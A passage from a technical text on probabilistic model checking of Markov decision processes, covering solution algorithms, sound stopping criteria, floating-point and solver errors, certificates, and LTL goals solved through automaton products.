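The players face a real choice when the die shows the basket and one tree holds two pieces of fruit while the other holds one. If the raven is two steps away, picking from the fuller tree leaves a winning probability of 19/24 ≈ 0.79, while emptying the other tree leaves 20/27 ≈ 0.74, because every later throw of an empty tree's fruit is wasted. The value at the start, 329/576 ≈ 0.5712, agrees with the one Volk and colleagues computed with Storm. They found that taking fruit from the tree with the most left is an optimal policy in the full game.

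The full game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose. The target in both queries is the end of the game, whoever wins. If the players do not win first, the raven eventually arrives, so every policy reaches this target with probability 1 and the two reward conventions agree. If the target were "players won", the standard convention would make the expected number of rounds infinite under every policy.

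The hand calculation works position by position because fruit never grows back and the raven never retreats. Hartmanns and colleagues describe a general version of this idea. The tool splits the model into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states that can all reach one another, and solves each component after the ones it leads to. Values within a component depend on each other, so the tool needs one of the following three methods to compute them.

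### Linear programming

A linear program asks for the minimum or maximum of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The maximum in the Bellman equations is not linear, but a number is at least as large as a maximum exactly when it is at least as large as each candidate. For maximum reachability probabilities, the program is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_s x_s\\
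\text{subject to}\quad & x_s \ge \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'} \quad \text{for every non-target } s \text{ and every action } a \text{ in } s,\\
& x_s = 1 \text{ for every target } s, \qquad 0 \le x_s \le 1 \text{ otherwise.}
\end{aligned}$$

The Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem implies that every list of numbers satisfying these inequalities is an upper bound on the true probabilities. The smallest such list is the least solution of the Bellman equations. Minimising the sum of the numbers finds this list, so the result is correct even when the model has end components.

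For the maximum probability of reaching Fail in the example, the constraints include $x_I \ge x_B$, $x_B \ge x_I$, $x_T \ge 0.2\,x_B + 0.8\,x_{Goal}$ and $x_B \ge 0.5 + 0.5\,x_{Goal}$. The smallest solution is $x_{Goal} = 0$, $x_I = x_B = 0.5$ and $x_T = 0.1$.

For minimum probabilities, the program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities. It must fix the value at 0 in advance for every state whose minimum probability is 0, because otherwise assigning 1 to every state would satisfy all the constraints. Expected rewards need an additional term $\mathrm{rew}(s)$ on the right-hand side.

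### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, works with policies and uses the equations of Markov chains to evaluate them:

1. Choose any memoryless deterministic policy.
2. Compute its value in every state by solving the equations of the induced chain.
3. In each state, look for an action that does strictly better when the next state has the value just computed. If there is one, switch to it.
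4. Repeat from step 2 until no state changes its action.

Starting from b in both I and B, the search for the maximum probability of Goal runs as follows:

| Round | In I | In B | Value of I | Value of T | Value of B | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t in I gives 0.54 |
| 2 | t | b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t in B gives 0.9 |
| 3 | t | t | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

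The word "strictly" in step 3 is necessary. In the last round, choosing b in I would also give 1, because B has the value 1, but switching to b would produce the policy that alternates between I and B and never reaches Goal.

Each round improves the policy, so no policy occurs twice, and the method stops with an exact answer if the arithmetic is exact. For minimum expected cost, where paths that miss the target have infinite cost, the first policy must reach the target with probability 1. If the search began with b in both states, every non-target state would have infinite value, and switching the action in a single state would not look like an improvement.

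### Value iteration

Value iteration continues the calculation for step-bounded formulas without a fixed step limit. Each round substitutes the current estimates into the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations. For Goal in the example, the estimate for I is 0.576 after four rounds, then 0.608, then 0.638. The true value is 1. The error then shrinks by about 8% per round and takes about 167 rounds to fall to a millionth.

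Each round takes little computation because it makes only one pass over the transitions and solves no equations. But the method normally reaches the exact value only in the limit, so it needs a stopping rule. The result can be badly wrong if the method simply stops once the values hardly change.

### What discounting would change

Reinforcement learning and operations research usually discount the future. A reward that arrives after $n$ steps counts only $\gamma^n$ times its size, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The Bellman equations then have a factor $\gamma$ in front of the sum. If $B_\gamma$ denotes one round of value iteration, any two estimates $x$ and $y$ satisfy

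$$\max_s |B_\gamma(x)_s - B_\gamma(y)_s| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |x_s - y_s|.$$

This is the contraction property, and much of the theory of reinforcement learning relies on it. It holds because each action's new value is a fixed reward plus $\gamma$ times an average of old values, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the largest difference. The equations therefore have only one bounded solution, and value iteration approaches it from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 1,375 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a million, however many states the model has. If no value changed by more than $\delta$ in the last round, the remaining error is at most $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

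Verification usually does without discounting because discounting favors early success, whereas a requirement on the probability of failure does not depend on when success occurs. Suppose reaching Goal after $n$ steps counts as $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always playing t has the value 0.875 in the example and playing b twice has 0.49. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 0.369 and 0.405, so the discounted optimum is now the policy that ends in Fail half the time.

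Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$, so value iteration is no longer guaranteed to shrink the distance between two value estimates. For example, $v = 0.5$ and $v = 1$ both solve the equations for reaching Fail, so value iteration leaves both unchanged and the distance between them stays the same. Merging end components restores a unique solution, but value iteration can still approach it extremely slowly.

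Hartmanns and colleagues discuss a Markov chain with two arms of $n$ states each. From the middle state, the run enters each arm with probability 1/2. Each later step takes it one state outwards or all the way back to the middle, again with probability 1/2 each. By symmetry, the run ends at the right-hand tip with probability 1/2. Reaching that tip takes $n$ consecutive steps to the right, so the probability of arriving at any particular step is at most $2^{-n}$. Value iteration's estimate for the middle state after $k$ rounds is therefore at most $k/2^n$. With $n = 20$, the chain has only 41 states, but value iteration takes more than 500,000 rounds to get within 0.01 of the answer.

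### Worst-case running time and the results of 2026

For a fixed discount factor, value iteration and policy iteration both run in polynomial time. Without discounting, both can take exponential time. Linear programming runs in polynomial time in either case. These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to which method is fastest on typical models.

Until November 2026, the known polynomial algorithms for linear programming were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depended on the number of digits in the probabilities as well as on the size of the model. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the numbers of states and actions. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a survey originally from 1995, noted that no strongly polynomial algorithm was known for general MDPs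 and that finding one for linear programming would provide it.

OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026) describes it in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* as deterministic and as an answer to the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. Applied to the linear programs above, it solves undiscounted reachability and expected rewards in strongly polynomial time. Kalai (2026) notes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that there is now also a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

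Another OpenAI result from the same day concerns the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. The method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the many-sided body defined by the constraints. OpenAI showed that on some such bodies even the shortest route between two corners has more than polynomially many edges. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no traditional simplex method can run in polynomial time on all linear programs.

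In discounted MDPs, however, a short route always exists, and the hard part is finding it. Littman and colleagues explain that the corners correspond to memoryless deterministic policies. Changing one state's action is a single move, so the optimal policy is never more moves away than there are states. They describe a family of MDPs, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, on which a simple form of policy iteration changes one state at a time, always the lowest-numbered one that it can improve. The first policy and the optimal one differ in a single state, but with $N$ states the method goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies, which is more than 500,000 for 42 states.

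The complexity of the usual form of policy iteration, which improves all states in the same round, took longer to settle. In April 2026, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* still listed as unknown whether this method runs in polynomial time for discounted MDPs when the discount factor is part of the input. In September, *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* showed that it does not, even for MDPs in which every action has only one possible outcome. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had found strongly polynomial algorithms for such deterministic MDPs in 1987, so the slow worst case comes from policy iteration, not from the problem.

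## When the computed probability can be trusted

For about a decade, probabilistic model checkers stopped value iteration when no value changed by more than a small threshold, typically 10⁻⁶, from one iteration to the next. If the values converge slowly, the changes can fall below this threshold long before the values are accurate, but users could easily mistake the threshold for the accuracy of the result.

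### Why a small change proves nothing

Suppose a state leads back to itself with probability 1 − 2·10⁻⁷, to Goal with probability 10⁻⁷ and to Fail with probability 10⁻⁷. With probability 1 the run leaves the loop at some point, and the two exits are equally likely, so the probability of reaching Goal is 0.5. Value iteration's estimate after $k$ rounds is the probability of reaching Goal within $k$ steps:

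$$x_k = \tfrac12\,(1-q_k), \qquad q_k = (1-2\cdot 10^{-7})^k,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the run is still in the loop.

Round $k$ raises the estimate by about $10^{-7} q_k$. A common rule is to stop when this increase, divided by the new estimate, falls below 10⁻⁶. That happens when $q_k$ reaches 5/6, after about 912,000 rounds, and the tool reports 1/12 ≈ 0.083. Testing the absolute increase instead gives an even worse result, because the first round raises the estimate by only 10⁻⁷, so the tool stops immediately and reports 10⁻⁷.

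At every iteration in this example, the remaining error is about five million times the last change. A smaller threshold would help here, but no threshold works for all models. If each exit has probability $p$ and the relative threshold is $\varepsilon$, the tool stops at a value near $p/(2p+\varepsilon)$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this value tends to 0 as $p$ shrinks, while the true value stays at 0.5.

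A single loop is easy to solve by hand, but the same slow movement can be spread over many states. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a five-state MDP whose true maximum probability is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248, and with 10⁻⁸ the result was 0.7497. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) states that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

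Haddad and Monmege drew attention to the problem in 2014 with the two-armed chain from the previous section, and later work also found wrong results on benchmarks from practice. The estimates start at 0 and, apart from rounding, never exceed the true values. When a requirement limits the maximum probability of failure, stopping too early therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

### Interval iteration

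Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration as a remedy. It runs value iteration on two lists of estimates, one starting at 0 and the other at 1 for the states that the graph analysis left undecided. The right-hand sides of the Bellman equations preserve order, so the first list never rises above the true values and the second never falls below them. The tool stops when the two lists differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ and reports the midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

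In the loop example, the lower bound is $\tfrac12(1-q_k)$ and the upper bound is $\tfrac12(1+q_k)$. After 912,000 rounds the interval still runs from 0.083 to 0.917, so the tool continues iterating. It needs about 66 million rounds to bring the error below 10⁻⁶. On the MDP with value 0.75, interval iteration gave correct results in both PRISM and Storm after roughly 300,000 rounds.

Expected rewards have no natural upper starting value, because the total reward can be arbitrarily large. In 2017, Baier, Klein and others published a method that computes one by first bounding the expected number of visits to each state. Hartmanns and Kaminski describe the resulting bounds as very conservative, so lowering them takes many rounds.

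### How end components freeze the upper bound

Interval iteration can run forever if the model contains an end component. Take a state with two actions. "Stay" leads back to the same state, and "gamble" leads to Goal or Fail with probability 1/2 each. The maximum probability of reaching Goal is 0.5, and its Bellman equation is

$$x = \max(x,\ 0.5).$$

The lower bound rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first round. The upper bound starts at 1 and remains there, because every round computes max(1, 0.5) = 1. The 1 in this maximum is the value of "stay", which copies the state's current upper bound, even though a run that always stays never reaches Goal.

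Collapsing each maximal end component (one not contained in a larger end component) into a single state fixes this problem. The new state keeps only the actions that can lead out of the component. In the example, "stay" is removed, the equation becomes $x = 0.5$, and the upper bound is correct after one round. Collapsing doesn't change the maximum probability, because a policy can move around inside the component until it reaches a state where its chosen exit action is available.

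The same repair works for the maximum probability of reaching Fail in the five-state MDP, where I and B form an end component. Merging the two states keeps action t from I and action b from B, and removes the two actions that only move between I and B. The merged state's upper bound then falls from 1 to exactly 0.5 within ten rounds.

Minimum probabilities do not need this step, because the graph search has already set the value of every end component outside the target to 0. For maximum probabilities, the tool must build a modified copy of the model, which uses more memory.

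### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Two later methods get an upper bound in other ways. Sound value iteration, by Quatmann and Katoen, also counts how many runs are still undecided. In a Markov chain, let $a_s$ be the probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps, and $b_s$ the probability that the run is still among the undecided states after $k$ steps. Let $u$ be the largest reachability probability of any undecided state, and suppose state $m$ has this value. From $m$, a run either succeeds within $k$ steps or continues from an undecided state, where its chance is at most $u$. So $u \le a_m + b_m u$, which gives $u \le a_m/(1-b_m)$. The tool does not know which state is $m$, so it takes the largest such quotient. The same argument with the smallest quotient gives a lower bound:

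$$a_s + b_s \min_t \frac{a_t}{1-b_t} \;\le\; x_s \;\le\; a_s + b_s \max_t \frac{a_t}{1-b_t}.$$

Here $t$ ranges over the undecided states, and $k$ must be large enough for every $b_t$ to be below 1.

In the loop example, the quotient is exactly 0.5 after one round, so both bounds are 0.5 and the calculation is finished. Under the policy that plays t in I and b in B, the five-state example has three undecided states, and the true probability of reaching Goal from I is 0.9. After three rounds, $a_I = 0.162$, $b_I = 0.828$, and the quotients of the undecided states are 0.942, 0.9 and 0.5. Sound value iteration then gives bounds of 0.576 and 0.942, while interval iteration gives 0.162 and 0.990. On benchmarks, Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20%. Sound value iteration also works for MDPs, again after collapsing end components, and it needs no upper starting value for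 expected rewards.

Optimistic value iteration starts from the observation that naive value iteration is usually close to the truth and merely cannot prove it. The method has three steps:

1. Run value iteration with the usual stopping rule. This gives a lower bound for every state.
2. Guess an upper bound by multiplying every value by $1+\varepsilon$.
3. Apply one round of the Bellman equations to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound, by the same fixed-point theorem that justifies the linear program for maximum probabilities. If the guess fails, return to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

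The tool may need several rounds before step 3 gives a clear answer. In the loop example, step 1 first stops at 0.083. The tool rejects the slightly larger guess because one more round raises it. In this example, a guess passes the test only if it is at least 0.5.

Hartmanns and Kaminski tested the method on 94 benchmark instances. In most cases it took less than 50% longer than naive value iteration, and naive value iteration gave a wrong answer on many of the instances where the overhead was large. They could not prove that their 2019 version always terminates, though it did on every model they tried. They also said that the method rarely needs end components collapsed. The stay-or-gamble example doesn't need it, because a guess just above 0.5 passes the test. But when Hartmanns and colleagues later used a more varied set of models, the method finished on several of those with end components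 only after the components were collapsed.

### A comparison on 80 benchmark instances

The broadest comparison of these methods is a journal study by Hartmanns and colleagues, published in March 2026. It covers 80 instances, each consisting of a model with fixed parameters and one property to compute. Of these, 50 come from a standard benchmark collection, 18 are grid worlds and 12 are models chosen for their end components. In preliminary runs on each instance, at least one algorithm took more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120 seconds. The study used two independently written tools, Storm and mcsta, which is part of the Modest Toolset, and connected them to ten linear-programming solvers. Each run had a time limit of 15 minutes.

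A result counted as wrong if its relative error exceeded 10⁻³, although the threshold for value iteration was 10⁻⁶. Reference values existed for 71 instances, so errors on the other nine would have gone unnoticed. The authors' manuscript gives these counts:

| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Naive value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
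| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear program, Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear program, Gurobi | mcsta | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Linear program, COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Linear program, HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear program, Mosek | mcsta | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| Linear program, CPLEX | mcsta | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| Linear program, Glop | mcsta | 19 | 0 | 61 |
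| Linear program, SoPlex | Storm | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| Linear program, SoPlex (exact) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Linear program, GLPK | Storm | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| Linear program, lp_solve | mcsta | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| Linear program, Z3 (exact) | Storm | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Linear programming has the best worst-case running time of these methods, yet it solved far fewer instances than value iteration. The table somewhat understates how well linear programming can perform, because these runs used hardly any preprocessing. In a separate experiment on different hardware, Gurobi produced 60 correct results when the tool solved the strongly connected components one after another.

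For policy iteration, the number of wrong results depended on how the tool evaluated each policy. Several iterative equation solvers produced between 3 and 10 wrong results. Optimistic value iteration and a direct solver based on Gaussian elimination produced none.

Naive value iteration was the fastest method overall in the study, and at least 90% of its results counted as correct in both tools. But nothing marks the wrong results, so a user who receives 79 numbers from Storm cannot tell which five are off by more than a thousand times the threshold. Despite its speed, naive value iteration also solved three fewer instances correctly in Storm than either optimistic value iteration or interval iteration.

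The rate of errors also depends on the kind of model. In a separate test, naive value iteration was wrong on many of 200 models from a system that monitors risk at run time. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state, much like the two-armed chain. An engineer comparing early design variants may accept the risk of a wrong result, but for a published bound on a failure probability, a guaranteed bound on the error is worth 50% more running time.

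The mcsta results complicate this advice. Two of the three sound methods gave more wrong results in that tool than the naive one did. Interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration 13, while optimistic value iteration gave 2. The paper attributes at least part of this to bugs in the code that collapses end components, which were being fixed; a proof that an algorithm is correct does not rule out such bugs in its implementation.

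Small differences in speed mean little in such comparisons. Storing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower, because the tools update values in place and normally start near the end of the model. When some of the runs were repeated on nine machines, the overall ranking held, but on individual instances a 30% advantage on one machine could disappear on another.

### Exact methods that return wrong answers

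Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory. To test implementations of them, Hartmanns and colleagues added a decision to the two-armed chain. In every state of the arms and in the middle, the player can either move as before or jump. A jump leads to the right-hand or left-hand tip with probability 1/2 each.

To maximise the probability of ending at the right-hand tip, the player should move everywhere except in the last state before the left-hand tip, and jump there. By symmetry, the run is equally likely to come to the end of either arm first. At the end of the right arm it wins with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the middle. At the end of the left arm it wins or loses, with probability 1/2 each. The value $x$ of the middle state therefore satisfies

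$$x = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x\right) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12,$$

which gives $x = 2/3$. The minimum probability is 1/3, again by symmetry.

With arms of 20 states, naive value iteration returned 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum. Storm's policy iteration was still correct at that length but failed on longer arms. Every floating-point linear-programming solver failed beyond some length. With default settings, Gurobi, COPT and CPLEX were correct only up to 18 states per arm, and SoPlex, the most robust, up to 34. Beyond these lengths, the solvers usually returned about 1/2, the value of jumping everywhere.

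The cause is the solvers' tolerance, the amount by which a solution may violate an inequality and still count as valid. Suppose a solver gives the middle state the value 1/2 and chooses the other values to fit. With arms of $n$ states, this violates only the linear program's inequality for moving out of the middle, and only by $2^{-(n+1)}$. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶. The violation is 1.9·10⁻⁶ for $n = 18$, which is too large, but 0.95·10⁻⁶ for $n = 19$, so Gurobi accepts the wrong solution. This calculation agrees with the measurements for Gurobi and HiGHS at all six tolerances tested. A smaller tolerance only moves the failure to longer arms. At 10⁻⁹, the smallest that Gurobi accepts, the results were correct up to $n = 28$.

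Policy iteration has a different weakness. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that its final answer can be off by more than $\varepsilon$ even when it evaluates every policy to within $\varepsilon$. Their counterexample has a start state with two actions. Action a succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails permanently. Action b leads to a second state, from which the run succeeds with probability $\delta/2$, fails with probability $\delta/2$ and otherwise returns to the start. Always choosing b therefore succeeds with probability 0.5.

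Suppose policy iteration begins with a. The true value of the start state under this policy is 0.1, and the value of the second state is

$$\tfrac{\delta}{2} + (1-\delta)\cdot 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4\,\delta.$$

Action b is therefore better by $0.4\,\delta$. But an $\varepsilon$-precise solver may return $0.1+\varepsilon$ for the start state. If $\delta < 2.5\,\varepsilon$, action b then looks worse than a, and the algorithm stops. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 2\cdot10^{-6}$, the algorithm returns about 0.1 when the true maximum is 0.5.

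One safe remedy is to evaluate each policy exactly. Another is to compute bounds for every action and choose an action only when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

### Rounding errors

The proof that interval iteration is correct assumes exact real numbers, but tools normally use 64-bit floating-point numbers. These cannot represent even 0.1 exactly, and the processor rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number it can store.

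In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested PRISM and Storm on a small Markov chain in which the probability of reaching the goal is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, so the formula `P<=0.5 [ F "goal" ]` is false. The next 64-bit floating-point number above 0.5 is about 10⁻¹⁶ away, so ordinary rounding turns the result into exactly 0.5. PRISM's default method accepted the formula, and Storm did too, even with its option for sound algorithms switched on. Both tools gave the correct answer when they calculated with exact fractions.

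The value 0.5 is accurate enough for any engineering purpose here, and only the true-or-false verdict is wrong. A tool that computes an interval could avoid the mistake by reporting "unknown" whenever the threshold lies inside it. Hartmanns found no sign that PRISM, Storm or mcsta made this check. He also points out that multiplying ordinary probabilities along a chain of retries, which are common in communication protocols, can produce equally tiny differences. In some models, such as random walks, a tiny change in one probability greatly changes the result.

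His remedy relies on current processors letting a program choose the direction of rounding. The tool rounds down in every operation on the lower bound and up in every operation on the upper bound, including when it first converts the model's probabilities. All the numbers are non-negative and the algorithm only adds, multiplies and compares them, so a smaller input never gives a larger output. The interval therefore contains the true value despite the rounding. It may stop shrinking before it reaches the requested width, because later improvements can be smaller than the spacing between floating-point numbers. The user can see this from the interval's width.

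### Exact fractions and their cost

Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it works poorly with value iteration because the numerators and denominators keep growing. In the loop example, the probability of staying is 4,999,999/5,000,000. After $k$ rounds the estimate contains the $k$-th power of this fraction, so after a million rounds the denominator has more than six million digits.

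Exact tools therefore usually use methods that finish after a finite number of operations. Storm combines policy iteration with Gaussian elimination. Another method, rational search, runs ordinary floating-point value iteration, looks for a simple fraction near the result and tests whether that fraction solves the equations exactly. If it does not, value iteration continues.

In the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, rational search solved 25 of the 80 instances. Exact policy iteration solved 27, or 50 when Storm processed the strongly connected components one at a time. Starting it from a policy suggested by value iteration raised the number further. Exact methods can therefore solve many mid-sized models, but floating-point methods still solve considerably more.

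### A verified implementation

In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) addressed the remaining gap between a correct algorithm and a correct program. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can check every step.

The first part of their proof shows that, after the graph analysis and the collapsing of end components, both bounds converge to the true reachability probabilities. The second part turns the abstract algorithm into an executable program in small steps, each with a proof that it preserves correctness. For example, one step replaces mathematical functions with arrays, and another replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers that use directed rounding. The result is code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into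 machine instructions.

The program is built into mcsta, and its reported speed is competitive with that of unverified tools. Earlier work verified the graph algorithms that find strongly connected components and maximal end components. The proof starts from a finished MDP, so it does not rule out errors in the code that generates the MDP from a modelling language.

Kohlen and colleagues also describe errors that paper proofs and ordinary testing had missed. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in the standard benchmark collection. mcsta's older implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

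### Certificates

Verifying a complete model checker takes a lot of work, and every new optimisation requires a new proof. Certificates avoid this work because a small verified program can use them to check the results of a fast, unverified model checker. Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates for reachability probabilities and expected rewards in arbitrary finite MDPs.

For upper bounds on maximum reachability probabilities, the certificate is a number $x_s$ between 0 and 1 for every state. The checker tests the constraints of the linear program for these probabilities, which are $x_s = 1$ in target states and, everywhere else,

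$$\max_a \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'} \;\le\; x_s.$$

Checking that numbers satisfy the linear program's inequalities takes much less work than finding the smallest numbers that do. In the five-state MDP, the solution for Fail assigns 0.5 to I and B and 0.1 to T, which certifies that the maximum probability from I is at most 0.5. For I, the two actions give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46 and 0.5, neither of which exceeds 0.5. The other states are just as quick to check, and the check is valid however the model checker found the numbers.

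The reversed inequality alone does not prove a lower bound, because the false solutions of the Bellman equations satisfy it too. One of them assigns 0.7 to I and B, where the true maximum is 0.5. The certificate therefore gives each state a second number that bounds its distance to the target. The distance may count only actions that preserve the claimed value, meaning that the average of $x$ over the next states is at least $x_s$. Every state with a positive claimed probability must have a finite distance.

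This extra condition rules out the false value 0.7. If I and B both have that value, the only action that can reach Fail is b in B, but its average is 0.5, so it does not count. The remaining actions lead from I to B and back, so no finite distance satisfies the condition. With the correct value 0.5, action b counts, the distance is 1 from B and 2 from I, and the certificate is valid.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm's interval iteration to output certificates, with little overhead. Using these programs, they were the first to formally certify reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. This standard collection supplied 50 of the 80 instances in the 2026 comparison, and researchers use its reference results to decide which answers from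 other tools count as wrong.

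## Temporal-logic goals and policies with memory

The methods so far compute the probability of reaching a set of states, but many LTL goals have a different form. For example, a robot that has to patrol two rooms forever never reaches a state in which its task is complete. Model checkers handle such goals by building a larger model that also records progress towards the goal, then computing the probability of reaching a set of states in that model.

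### A goal that needs one bit of memory

Suppose a robot starts in a centre state C. Action left takes it to state L, action right takes it to state R, and from either side it returns to C. It should visit both sides infinitely often, which in LTL is

`(G F "left") & (G F "right")`

Here `G F` means that from every point on the path, another visit still lies ahead.

A memoryless deterministic policy makes the same choice on every visit to C, so it never visits one of the two sides and meets the goal with probability 0. A policy that alternates between left and right meets the goal with probability 1 and needs only one bit of memory to record which side comes next. A policy that tosses a coin on each visit to C needs no memory and also succeeds with probability 1, although an endless series of lefts remains possible.

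Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, for LTL goals in general, some deterministic policy with finite memory is optimal. An automaton for the goal shows what such a policy has to remember.

### The product of model and automaton

A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence of labels. Some of its transitions count as accepting, and a run is accepting if it takes such transitions infinitely often. The automaton for the robot's goal has two states, "left due" and "right due". It starts in "left due" and moves to "right due" when it reads the label "left". From there, it moves back when it reads "right", and this transition is accepting. All other labels leave its state unchanged. The accepting transition occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both sides infinitely often.

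The product runs the robot and the automaton side by side. Each of its states pairs a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. The MDP moves with its usual probabilities, and the automaton reads the label of each state that the robot enters. Of the six possible pairs, the robot can reach four:

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| C, left due | left | L, right due |
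| C, left due | right | R, left due |
| C, right due | left | L, right due |
| C, right due | right | R, left due (accepting) |
| L, right due | (return) | C, right due |
| R, left due | (return) | C, left due |

This automaton is deterministic: each state has exactly one next state for each label. Some LTL formulas, such as `F G "safe"` ("from some point on, always safe"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. For these, tools can use a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(T_i, R_i)$ of state sets. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits $T_i$ only finitely often and $R_i$ infinitely often.

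### Accepting end components

If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 each of the action's possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often. Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often therefore form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, once a run is in an end component, some policy can keep it there and take all of the component's actions infinitely often with probability 1.

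An end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. A suitable policy meets the goal with probability 1 from any state in an accepting end component, while a run that never settles in such a component meets the goal with probability 0. The maximum probability of meeting the LTL goal is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. For a Rabin pair, the tool first removes the states in $T_i$ and then searches for end components that contain a state from $R_i$.

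To find the maximal end components, the tool splits the graph into strongly connected components, removes every action that might lead out of its component, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. *INTERLEAVE* (Singh, 2025) speeds this up by removing such actions while the search for components is still running.

In the robot example, all four product states form one accepting end component, so the maximum probability is 1. If the robot first had to climb a staircase and got stuck there permanently with probability 0.1, the maximum would be 0.9. To find the minimum probability over all policies, the tool builds the automaton for the negated formula, computes the maximum probability of satisfying that formula, and subtracts it from 1.

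### Reading the policy back

In the product, a memoryless deterministic policy is enough for a Büchi condition. It maximises the probability of reaching an accepting end component and, once inside one, always picks an action that can bring the run closer to an accepting transition. The run then takes such a transition with probability 1, and the same argument applies after each one.

For the robot, this policy chooses left in "C, left due" and right in "C, right due". To use it on the original MDP, we turn the automaton's states into the memory of a finite-state controller. Such a controller has a set of modes, an initial mode, a rule that picks an action from the current state and mode, and a rule that updates the mode after each step. The robot's controller starts in mode "left due", switches to "right due" when the robot arrives at L, and switches back when the robot arrives at R. A controller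 built this way never needs more modes than the automaton has states.

### Policies that people can read

A reader may learn little from a policy written as a table, even if the policy is correct. In First Orchard, the players have a choice in the 3,040 states where the die shows the basket and at least two trees still bear fruit. The rule of picking from the fullest tree replaces the table entries for all these states.

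Decision trees are a common format for such rules. Each inner node tests a property of the state, and each leaf gives an action. A tree with seven comparisons between pairs of fruit trees is enough for First Orchard. If the tests could only compare one variable with a fixed number, the decision tree would be much larger. Finding the smallest tree is computationally hard, and practical methods usually add one test at a time. They can ignore states that the policy never enters, and when several actions are equally good, they can choose the one that gives the simplest tree.

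To find a controller with little memory, one can fix the number of modes, search for a controller of that size that meets the required probability, and add a mode if none exists. A deterministic controller needs two modes to achieve the robot's goal. A simplified policy may perform worse than the original, so the model checker should evaluate it on the Markov chain it induces.

A template is another compact format, and it describes many policies at once. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) builds on templates with three kinds of rule. An action can be forbidden, allowed only finitely often, or required infinitely often if its state keeps recurring. The patrolling robot's template requires it to go both left and right infinitely often if C keeps recurring. Alternating and coin tossing both comply, and so does a policy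 that goes left nine times out of ten because the right-hand corridor is crowded. The operator can therefore change the policy while the robot is running without solving the model again. If the goal only has to hold with probability at least λ, the template also needs a numerical certificate, which proves that the run stays, with at least this probability, inside a region where the template guarantees success.

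### Why ordinary nondeterministic automata fail

The product has up to $|S| \cdot |Q|$ states, where $S$ is the set of model states and $Q$ the set of automaton states, so large automata require more computation. Nondeterministic Büchi automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. They may have several next states for the same label, and they accept a sequence if at least one run is accepting. But choosing the next state in an accepting run can require knowing future labels.

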